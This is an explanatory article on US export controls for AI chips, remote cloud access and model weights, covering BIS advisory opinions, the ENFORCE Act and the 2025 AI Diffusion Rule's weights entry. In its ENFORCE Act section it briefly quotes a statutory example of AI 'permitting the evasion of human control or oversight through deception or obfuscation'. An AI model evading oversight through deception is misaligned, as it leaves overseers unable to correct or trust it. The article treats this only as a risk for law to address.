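# US bills to extend export controls from AI chips to model weights and remote cloud access

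## How US export law treats chips, software and rented computing

Export controls are rules that require a government license before certain goods, software or know-how can go to certain countries, organizations or uses. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Those controls apply mainly to the physical chip, so a Chinese company that could not buy one could usually still rent access to one over the internet from a data center in another country. A trained AI model is a file, so a company can send it abroad without moving any chips. Members of Congress have introduced bills to bring rented computing and AI models under export control, and the Commerce Department has written rules on both. How much these bills and rules change depends on what the older law already covers,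 which is determined by a few definitions.

### The statute and the regulations

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its section titled *Authority of the President* directs the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, carries out these controls by writing and enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Lawyers often call the regulated goods "dual-use", meaning that they have civilian and military applications, but the EAR also cover purely commercial goods. Weapons come under separate State Department rules, and the Treasury Department runs economic sanctions.

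Congress limited this power in the policy statement of the U.S. Code's chapter *Export Control Reform*. The government is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary for national security or to significantly further US foreign policy.

ECRA defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, so a service is not an item. "Technology" includes the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An AI chip is a commodity, and the instructions for making one are technology.

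ECRA names three things that a person can do with an item:

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so an emailed file counts as much as a crated server.
- A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, for example when a distributor in Malaysia sends US servers on to China.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change in the end use or end user of an item inside one foreign country, as when one Malaysian firm sells its servers to another.

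Sharing technology with a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export, usually called a "deemed export". For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an engineer who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to India. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, limits deemed exports to releases of technology or of source code, the form of a program that people can read. Object code, the form that machines run, does not count. A release occurs when the foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or code, or receives it in speech or writing. Letting a foreign person run a job on a machine is not a release, provided that the person learns nothing controlled about how the machine works.

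### How a license requirement arises

BIS has jurisdiction only over items that are "subject to the EAR". These include everything in the United States, even goods in transit, and every US-origin item wherever it is. Foreign-made goods qualify if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations. For some goods the threshold is zero. The foreign direct product rules also cover certain foreign-made goods produced with specified US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on it. These rules matter for AI chips because TSMC makes them in Taiwan for Nvidia, the leading US designer.

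A transaction can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may proceed with a transaction unless the EAR requires authorization. In the 2019 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the questions for an exporter are what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it.

An exporter of AI chips first looks up the chip's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code on BIS's Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination against the controls for that code. The exporter also checks the buyer against BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. End-use controls cover forbidden uses, such as work on missiles, and can apply to goods that would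 otherwise need no license. Products with no entry on the Commerce Control List are labeled EAR99 and mostly need no license.

Some license requirements also apply to the person rather than the item. US persons, including citizens and US companies, need a license to knowingly support certain weapons programs or military-intelligence users. This applies to US persons anywhere in the world, even if nothing subject to the EAR is transferred. This is the only part of the general scheme in which BIS plainly regulates services, and it covers a short list of activities that does not include training a commercial AI model.

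### AI chips since October 2022

BIS imposed its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022 and later tightened them. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below the thresholds. The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025, reversed itself within months, and in December 2025 said it would allow the much more powerful Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). In January 2026 BIS moved license applications for those two chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It capped shipments of each chip at half of that chip's US sales and required exporters to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screen their own users. The chips also pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including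 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back imports to favor domestic chips. The first H200s arrived in August 2026 under Chinese import licenses (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. On November 18, 2026, Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending October 25, and had then stopped. US policy still allowed licensed H200 sales at that date. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason for stopping and had no current plans for more shipments, while some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

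A Chinese company that keeps its chips outside China has to use them over a network. It could also use chips it does not own this way, including types of chip that BIS would never license for sale to it.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Villasenor's 2011 paper *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, traces the difficulty to the fact that export control is mostly about movement. Privacy law concerns who can see data, and jurisdiction often depends on where it is. An export lawyer who finds controlled data on a server in Europe wants to know whether it came from the United States.

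Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents a thousand AI chips in a Virginia data center for three months and trains a model on them. The chips stay in Virginia, so nobody has exported a commodity. The company receives no chip designs or source code, so no technology has been released. It has bought a service, but it also sends training data into the United States and takes out a finished model, which might well be an "item" under export law.

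BIS addressed most questions about rented computing in an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009, long before chips were rented on today's scale. (An advisory opinion is a letter in which the agency applies its rules to facts that a company describes.) In response to a provider of computing services, BIS wrote that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the user non-public manuals or controlled software to make the service work, sending those items is an export, but providing the computing capacity is still not.

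BIS then considered who exports the data that a user takes out of the cloud. Under the EAR, an exporter must be in the United States, have the power to decide whether and how an item goes abroad, and be a "principal party in interest", meaning a party that gets the main benefit of the deal. BIS concluded that the provider is not the exporter, because the user gets that benefit. But the user in BIS's analysis was abroad, and so could not be the exporter either. Unless the provider acts as the user's agent, the transaction therefore has no exporter. On that reasoning, the Virginia data center does not export the model when the Shenzhen company takes it home.

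A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS kept one exception, which requires a US provider to get a license if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that the service will do so. But the provider in the 2009 request had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running, and a company in that position will rarely know enough to need a license.

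The fourth of the five questions is less well known but more relevant to the current debate, because it concerned an existing BIS restriction on remote use. License Exception APP allowed companies to ship certain computers without a license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, on site or remotely. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to cloud services where a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. The reason was practical, and it would apply much less well to a customer who leases an identified cluster of AI chips for months.

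Even after the opinion, a US company that uses a cloud service may be responsible for an export. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), a law firm's alert, describes a US company that uploads controlled technical data to a US provider's cloud, where a third party in India downloads it. Nixon Peabody expected the government to hold the uploading company accountable, because the provider sold only a service and the person in India is outside the United States. If the user is foreign and the data is its own, nobody may be responsible.

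#### Foreign staff and software that stays on the server

Two later opinions built on the first. The next one, dated January 11, 2011, is titled "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" in BIS's list of *Advisory opinions*. BIS said that cloud companies do not need a license for the foreign nationals they employ as network administrators, who may see controlled technology that customers have stored. Showing technology to a foreign national may be a deemed export, but BIS reasoned that the provider is not an exporter and so makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors material that users have generated.

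Clif Burns, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), thought this plainly wrong. He argued that a person who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter without being an exporter, which is the case the word "deemed" exists to cover. The text of the rules makes this criticism hard to answer. Nixon Peabody pointed out a practical consequence as well. If neither the provider nor its administrator is exporting, only the customer can be liable, and no contract with the provider can shift that liability.

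BIS issued the last of the three opinions, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, on November 13, 2014. It concerned programs that customers use on the provider's server without downloading them. BIS saw no export of software when a foreign user sends data to a US server, which processes the data and sends it back, but said the exchange might still involve an export of technology. Under the opinion, a provider that places its software on a server abroad to serve customers from there is exporting it, but a foreign government agency that then uses the software remotely causes no reexport.

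BIS looked at whether a copy of the software had moved, and none had. *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a post on Export Law Blog, called this a "literalist view of software exports". Someone abroad who runs Adobe Photoshop on a US server gets everything that a person with an installed copy gets, apart from a slight lag. DeButts (2014), writing when the third opinion appeared, summarized the first as meaning that providers did not have to police transfers their users initiated.

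The same logic applies to hardware abroad. Sending Nvidia's chips to a data center in Malaysia is an export or reexport, and BIS can require a license for it. The chips stay in Malaysia even if a customer in China later logs in to use them.

#### The encryption rule of 2016

The opinions had left users exposed. A company that backed up its email to a server overseas could be exporting whatever controlled technology happened to be in the messages, possibly without knowing which country the server was in. In June 2016 BIS amended the EAR to deal with this. Under section 734.18, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets these conditions:

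- the material is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it, so that it is never readable between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it;
- the encryption meets a named federal standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

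*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that a company does not export controlled material when the email containing it is backed up abroad. An export occurs only when the company gives the password or key that opens the material to someone abroad or to a foreign person in the United States.

BIS thus treats an export as occurring when a person can read the data, rather than when the data travels. The rule applies only to technology and software and does not affect who may use a chip. Its conditions also suit storage better than computing, because a server normally has to decrypt data before working on it.

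### How far the opinions reach

Latham & Watkins lists the weaknesses of the three opinions: each depends on its facts, they address the obligations of providers rather than users, and BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned at the end of the 2009 letter that any change in the facts could change the obligations. The provider in that letter had no view of its customers' programs. A company that rents out a dedicated AI cluster and helps the tenant keep a training run going is in a quite different position. Section 734.3 of the EAR also says that nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. The opinions cover only BIS's own rules, and the 2009 letter reminded the provider that Treasury sanctions might require a license to serve certain countries or people even where the EAR allowed it.

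The 2009 and 2014 opinions do not address the argument that renting chips to a new tenant is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end user within one foreign country. A new tenant for a rack of chips in Malaysia is arguably a new end user. But the definition fits poorly, because the tenant may be in another country and the chips stay with their owner.

Cloud companies came to rely on these letters. Scott Wise and colleagues at the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in January 2026 that the companies had built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not exporting. BIS has qualified that understanding in limited ways. In December 2024 it provided that a software key that lets a customer use a piece of hardware needs the same authorization as the hardware. This treats permission to use a machine much like the machine itself, but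 the section covers only license keys, not ordinary cloud accounts. In 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS went further and issued guidance on AI training. It warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could assist military-intelligence or weapons work in China and other D:5 countries, and that the end-use controls might then require a license.

As that guidance shows, BIS has some authority to require a license for training models on remote chips, where the provider knows or has strong reason to suspect a forbidden use. It lacked a way to require one just because a Chinese company with an ordinary commercial purpose was using chips remotely. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has said that BIS has no authority to require a license when bad actors train models on remote chips, which is too strong.

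### Use without shipment, and models apart from chips

This hardly mattered before the chip controls of 2022, because few people cared which foreign companies rented American servers. Under the controls, according to Latham & Watkins, buyers in China could no longer receive the best chips, but the rules generally did not stop them from using the same chips remotely in the United States, or in any country to which the chips could be exported without a license. Where an export needs a license, BIS can partly address the problem by making limits on later users a condition of the license. It cannot do this for chips that never needed a license, or for chips installed in the United States, which have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is meant to address this gap.

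An AI model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what it produces, and whoever has the file containing them can run and modify the model. Unlike renting out a chip, sending this file abroad looks like an ordinary export. But a license requirement on a chip does not extend to the models trained on it. Models are classified separately, and until January 2025 the Commerce Control List had no entry for model weights. If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, BIS generally cannot control them because the EAR excludes published material.

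Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access to the answers. BIS's 2014 opinion was about storefronts and did not mention AI, but its reasoning fits this business closely. A customer in Beijing who sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets a reply has used the software without receiving a copy, and BIS's position was that this kind of use did not count as exporting software.

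## The ENFORCE Act: authority over AI systems and the people who work on them

In May 2024, four members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), H.R. 8315, known as the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have amended ECRA so that BIS could require a license to send a dangerous AI system abroad, or for Americans to help anyone build one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on May 22, 2024, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025.

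The committee amended the bill before approving it. The provisions described here come from the version introduced on May 8, the latest text listed on LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB8315*.

### What counts as a covered AI system

The bill defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights and any other associated numerical parameters. It used a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, but the bill's new powers applied only to "covered" AI systems.

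The Commerce Department was to define the term by regulation. Until it did, an interim definition would have applied from the day the bill became law. This took in systems with high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy, and it gave three examples of how a system might pose one:

- by substantially lowering the barrier for experts or non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
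- by enabling offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- by permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

These were only examples, so a model that was very good at planning air strikes might also have counted. The third example is a little odd in an export law, because a model that deceives its overseers is at least as dangerous to the country that built it as to anyone abroad.

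The bill covered a system without a dangerous ability if it "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" one. Suppose a developer removes everything about dangerous viruses from a biology model's training data, so the finished model cannot help anyone design a pathogen. The model would probably still have been covered if a competent team could restore the missing knowledge with a few days of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The bill set no limit on the skill, money or time that the modification might take. With enough chips and data, a team can adapt most capable models to most purposes, so the reach of the definition would have depended on how BIS read "foreseeably".

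The definition also covered a system "even if" its developer supplied it with technical measures to stop users from exploiting the dangerous ability, such as training it to refuse certain requests. This makes sense for a weights file, because anyone who has the file can train the refusals away. It makes less sense for a closed-weight model, because the developer keeps the weights and can continue to filter requests and close abusers' accounts. The definition did not distinguish between the two, although BIS could have done so when deciding what needed a license.

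The bill would also have covered a system, even without evidence that it was dangerous, if people could reasonably expect it to have the dangerous abilities. They might expect this, for example, because the system was technically similar to, or performed as well as, models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. If one laboratory found that its new model could break into corporate networks, a rival's model with the same test scores might have been covered before anyone had tested whether it could do the same.

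Most of this wording came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which developers had to report their safety tests to the government. The bill's version was broader. It had no minimum size, whereas the order applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. It also dropped the word "easily" from the order's wording about models that someone could modify. Finally, it covered models that could help experts make weapons, as well as the non-experts covered by the order, and a model may well speed up a trained virologist's work before it can guide a beginner through it. A loose definition does limited harm when the consequence is a report to the government, but under the bill it could have been a prohibition on sale, with criminal penalties.

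The sponsors described the bill's scope more narrowly than they had drafted it. Their announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*, said BIS would get no authority over existing systems, or over advanced systems that do not threaten national security. The bill's definition supports the claim about non-threatening systems, but nothing in the introduced text exempted existing ones. It covered any system that "exhibits" the listed abilities, including one already on sale. The sponsors may have meant that no model of May 2024 was dangerous enough to qualify, but BIS would have been free to disagree.

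#### The final definition

The Secretary of Commerce had 365 days from enactment to issue regulations with a final definition, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and was to update it as necessary. The interim definition would stay in force until the regulations came out, even if they were late.

The bill gave the Secretary very little direction. The final definition had to take account of "technical and non-technical factors", including those that would best promote national security, but it did not have to keep the three example dangers or define systems by their capabilities. Commerce could have chosen a threshold of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. It could also have made the definition much narrower or wider than the interim one, and Congress would have had no vote on the result.

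Section 1758 of ECRA already tells the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Before identifying one, agencies must consider whether other countries are developing it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The ENFORCE Act set none of these conditions for covered AI systems.

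### Licenses for people as well as files

ECRA's existing controls on US persons cover a short list of activities, mostly support for weapons programs and military-intelligence users. The bill would have added a sentence to the same section providing that the President "may control" the activities of US persons, wherever they are, relating to specific covered AI systems. The sentence also covered the emerging and foundational technologies that agencies identify under section 1758, so a future administration might have used it to control some quantum computing or biotechnology work.

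For these purposes, a US person is a citizen or permanent resident, a company organized under US law, or anyone physically in the United States. An Indian engineer on a work visa is a US person while in California but not after returning to Bangalore, whereas an American citizen is a US person in either place.

Under the bill, the President could require a US person to apply for a Commerce Department license to export, reexport or transfer a covered AI system. The President could also require one for any activity that "may support" the system's design, development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair, or the performance of services relating to it.

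The bill's drafters took these words almost exactly from ECRA's license requirement for support to weapons programs, substituting a new list of items. The only change of substance was that the President "may" require a license for AI systems, whereas ECRA says the President "shall" require one for weapons. A House Foreign Affairs Committee summary stressed that the bill gave BIS the authority to control covered systems without obliging it to do so. If the bill had passed and BIS had issued no rule, nobody would have needed a new license.

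The license power extended to items "not subject to control" under ECRA, whereas ordinary export controls depend on jurisdiction over the item. Suppose a company in Paris trains a model in France, and its American employee in Singapore sends the weights to a customer in Shenzhen. If the file contains nothing controlled and has never been in the United States, it is probably not subject to the EAR, which would leave BIS without authority over the transfer. Under the bill, BIS could have required the American employee, but not a French colleague, to get a license to send the file.

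Both new powers had a weakness, which was that they applied only to US persons. If an American developer sold a covered model to a German company under license, and the German company passed it to a Chinese one, the second transfer would be a reexport by a foreign person, which the bill's license power would not have covered. BIS would have had to rely on its ordinary jurisdiction over US-origin items, which the bill's sponsors thought was unclear.

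### An American engineer in a foreign laboratory

An American software engineer could move to Abu Dhabi and join a local laboratory that has trained its own model. The engineer's job would be to fine-tune that model to find security flaws in software, and the engineer would bring no files from home.

In May 2024 this work needed no license unless some other restriction applied. The laboratory's model was not a US item. The engineer might share know-how with colleagues that could count as technology, but general knowledge of how to train a language model was not listed on the Commerce Control List. The existing controls on US persons would have applied if the engineer knew that the work was for, say, a missile program or a Chinese military-intelligence agency, but that is not the case here.

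Under the ENFORCE Act, the first question would have been whether the model was covered. A model that can find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software matches the second example in the interim definition. The definition was not limited to American systems, so it would not matter that the laboratory is foreign. Nor would it matter if the model was mediocre at the task when the engineer arrived, because the engineer's job is to improve it, which makes the modification foreseeable.

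BIS would then have needed to issue a rule requiring a license for this kind of work. If it had, fine-tuning would have fallen under "development", and the engineer would have needed the license before starting, even if working by video call from California and even though nothing would cross a border. An engineer who went ahead without one could have faced ECRA's penalties for willful violations, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

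The bill's full title refers to "foreign adversaries", but its operative clauses named no country. An American at a laboratory in London would therefore have been in the same position as one in Abu Dhabi, though neither city is in an adversary country. BIS could have confined its rule to China and other countries in Country Group D:5, and very likely would have.

The harder cases involve people who work less directly on the model. "May support" is easy to satisfy, and the clause did not require the person to know what the work was for. An American who cleans up training data for the Abu Dhabi laboratory supports development, and one who maintains its data center's cooling system arguably does too. BIS's existing rule on US persons applies only to people who know what they are supporting. The bill let BIS decide whether to include a similar condition in any rule on AI, and the agency probably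 would have done so.

The power could not stop the laboratory from getting the work done, because the laboratory could hire someone who was not a US person, such as a Canadian. A control on US persons is most useful where Americans have skills that are hard to replace. That was plausibly true of some kinds of AI research in 2024, but the sponsors offered no evidence on how many Americans worked in Chinese AI laboratories or how much those laboratories depended on them.

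#### Selling answers and renting chips

The clause on supporting activities could have let BIS control remote access to AI models, though the sponsors did not publicize this. Under the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion, an American developer does not export software when its model answers a query from Beijing. But the developer is a US person and is plainly performing a service relating to its AI system, so BIS could have required a license for the user's account if the model was covered.

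The same reasoning applies to rented chips. If a Shenzhen firm rents a cluster in Virginia and trains a covered model on it, the cloud company is carrying on an activity that may support the model's development, even though it exports nothing. The ENFORCE Act would therefore have closed part of the remote-access gap, but only for American providers and the most dangerous models. It would not have covered a data center owned by a Malaysian company, or rentals for less dangerous purposes. The sponsors presented the bill as being about AI systems and the people who build them, and a separate bill dealt with remote access to chips.

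### Whether BIS already had the authority

The committee justified the bill in its summary by saying that under existing law BIS lacked "the clear legal authority" to control the transfer of AI systems, so a leading American AI company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee and led the sponsors, similarly argued that BIS could stop advanced chips from reaching China but had no equally clear power over the AI systems built with them. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat and another sponsor, went further in the announcement, saying that current law did not give the national security agencies the authority they needed.

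By contrast, *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems*, by the law firm Fenwick, pointed out that ECRA already let BIS identify and regulate emerging technologies, and that BIS had controlled some specific uses of AI software. In January 2020, for example, BIS began to require a license for certain software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. According to Fenwick, BIS had simply not yet imposed broad controls on AI, and the bill would "expand and clarify" what it could do.

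The two sides were partly talking about different things. In May 2024, an American company could indeed sell most AI models to most Chinese customers without a license, because the Commerce Control List had no entry for them. But BIS writes that list itself, so it may already have had the power to control those models without having used it.

Whether existing law covers model weights is a narrow but real legal question. ECRA covers only items, and a weights file is awkward to classify as one. Under the EAR, software consists of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers that do nothing until a program loads them, so a company resisting a license requirement could argue that they are not software. It would be much harder to argue that they are not technology, because technology includes the information needed to use an item, and nobody can run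 a trained model without its weights. BIS evidently thought its authority was sufficient, because in January 2025 it created ECCN 4E091 for model weights (the "E" denotes technology) without the Act.

Naming model weights in the statute would have settled the argument over BIS's authority to control them, which would have been of some help to an agency that expects to be sued. But even without the bill, BIS could have added a control list entry, put a particular buyer on the Entity List, or applied its end-use controls to sales it had reason to think would help a Chinese weapons program. The sponsors' summary greatly overstated the bill's benefit by warning that without it companies could sell threatening AI systems to Chinese firms "with no way for BIS to respond".

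The sponsors had a better case for controls on people. The summary also warned that American researchers could work in Chinese laboratories on AI systems capable of producing advanced bioweapons or hacking American infrastructure, and that BIS would again have no way to respond. This was overstated for bioweapons, since a US person already needs a license to knowingly support a biological weapons program. But a laboratory that builds a general-purpose model is not running a weapons program, even if the model could help someone who is. ECRA's list of activities did not cover an American working on such a model for an ordinary commercial employer.

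BIS had found a way around that list once before. In October 2022 it required licenses from Americans who helped certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, although chipmaking is not on the list either. It justified the rule by the risk that the chips would end up in weapons programs or with military-intelligence users. The agency's 2025 guidance on AI training uses the same reasoning, which works only when BIS can point to a weapons or military-intelligence use. The reasoning becomes strained when the concern is what a model might do regardless of who uses it. According to *US lawmakers advance bill to make it easier to curb exports* (Alper, 2024), a Reuters report, this part of the bill would give the Commerce Department "express authority" to bar Americans from developing risky AI systems with foreigners.

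The power over AI work was mostly new, whereas BIS already had most of the power over weights. In the committee's modest example, BIS could use the bill to require leading American laboratories to carry out security checks before collaborating with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

### The committee vote and the end of the bill

McCaul introduced the bill with Krishnamoorthi, John Moolenaar (R-Michigan) and Susan Wild (D-Pennsylvania). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were the senior Republican and Democrat on the House's select committee on competition with China. Eight more members joined them, including Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Michael Lawler of New York, who later championed the Remote Access Security Act. The full group had eight Republicans and four Democrats.

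The committee's notice of May 14, *Chairman McCaul Announces HFAC Markup on Various Measures* (2024), scheduled the bill and fourteen other measures for a markup on May 16, eight days after the bill was introduced. (A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.) The committee did not vote until May 22. By then McCaul had a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text of a bill. It is among the documents on the committee's page *Markup of Various Measures*.

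The day before the vote, a group of civil rights, civil liberties and open technology organizations objected to the bill in a letter published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024). They feared that the Commerce Department could use the bill to ban the online publication of AI systems. In his markup remarks, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul responded that BIS would be able to craft controls on closed AI systems without affecting open-source models. The bill as introduced did not distinguish between open and closed systems. McCaul also cited a recent industry poll in which 64 percent of respondents supported the bill's main provisions, but he did not name the pollster or the questions.

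The committee then approved the amended bill by 43 votes to 3, according to the official announcement, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). Neither McCaul's published remarks nor the trade press reports of the vote named the three members who voted no or gave their reasons. *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, quoted Tobias Mann, a journalist at The Register, who thought it unclear how the government would enforce such restrictions.

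Committee approval made the bill eligible for a vote by the full House, but the House never held one. Supporters could also try to attach its measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense bill that Congress passes every year and that members often try to use for measures that might not get their own vote. In June 2024, members offered dozens of trade and investment amendments to the House version. One bipartisan amendment would "clarify" that BIS has authority to restrict exports of AI software to foreign adversaries, especially China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* (2024).

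That description is narrower than the bill of May 8. It mentions only software and adversaries, but the bill also covered hardware and the work of US persons, and its powers applied to every country. Clarifying an authority also implies that it already exists, which was Fenwick's position more than Krishnamoorthi's. But the description is one sentence in a trade newsletter and may omit a good deal, so an amendment could have kept the power over US persons.

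The amendment did not become law either. The ENFORCE Act would have put its definitions of AI systems and model weights in paragraph 15 of ECRA's list of definitions. That paragraph was still vacant two years later, in June 2026, when Lawler proposed adding the Remote Access Security Act to a later defense bill. The text of his proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would insert a definition of "remote access" there.

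McCaul has since turned to how BIS handles applications under its existing powers. In April 2026, he urged the Foreign Affairs Committee to support H.R. 8284, which would hold BIS to a presumption of denial for exports of sensitive technology (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026).

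## The 2025 rule that put model weights on the control list

In January 2025, the month the ENFORCE Act expired, BIS used its existing powers to put AI model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The control was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on January 13, a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the weights control on November 19, 2026, having never enforced it.

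Most of the rule was about chips. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Companies from 18 allies could mostly buy freely, while China and the other countries in Country Group D:5 stayed under a presumption of denial. BIS capped each remaining country at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. TPP, the EAR's measure of chip power, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The cap equaled roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country, though data center operators that passed a BIS review could get more.

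### What the new entry covered

BIS chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish a model's architecture, or competitors can work it out, but the model produces nonsense without its weights. Anyone with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. If a terrorist group obtained the weights once, it could keep the model's abilities permanently and pass copies to others.

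The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless an exclusion applied. BIS called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It did not control models below that threshold because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same threshold for its reporting requirement.

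An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The rule included a formula for estimating the total, derived from a simple network with one layer and N weights. Running one piece of data through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working backward to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. The same estimate works reasonably well for a large language model, where D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

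| Hypothetical model | Calculation | Operations | Reaches 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion weights, 17 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

The second and third models would probably be almost equally capable, but only the third is over the threshold. Another 10^25 operations of fine-tuning or other later training would put the second over it too, because the rule also counted those stages.

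A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its weights for each token, so training it takes fewer operations than training a model of the same size that uses all of them. If the second model used 50 billion of its trillion weights at a time, training it would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

BIS also tried to stop developers from staying under the threshold through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose the trillion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens got a fifth of those tokens from its developer's previous closed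 model, which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would be at least 1.3 × 10^26, and the weights would need a license.

#### Open, fine-tuned and weaker models

The entry excluded any model whose weights were published. The EAR do not cover published material, and BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for now. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

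The rule did not control a closed model made by fine-tuning an open one unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text takes precedence.) For example, if a company took an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total would exceed the control threshold, but the exclusion would apply. If the company added 4 × 10^25, the exclusion would not apply.

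BIS also excluded some closed models because it saw no point in controlling a model when anyone could download a better one. The preamble describes the excluded models as "less powerful" than the best open model, but the regulatory text compares training operations instead. An exporter had to estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26, the control did not apply to closed models trained with fewer operations than that. A developer that had trained a model inefficiently, using 4 × 10^26 operations, would still have needed a license even if the open model was better.

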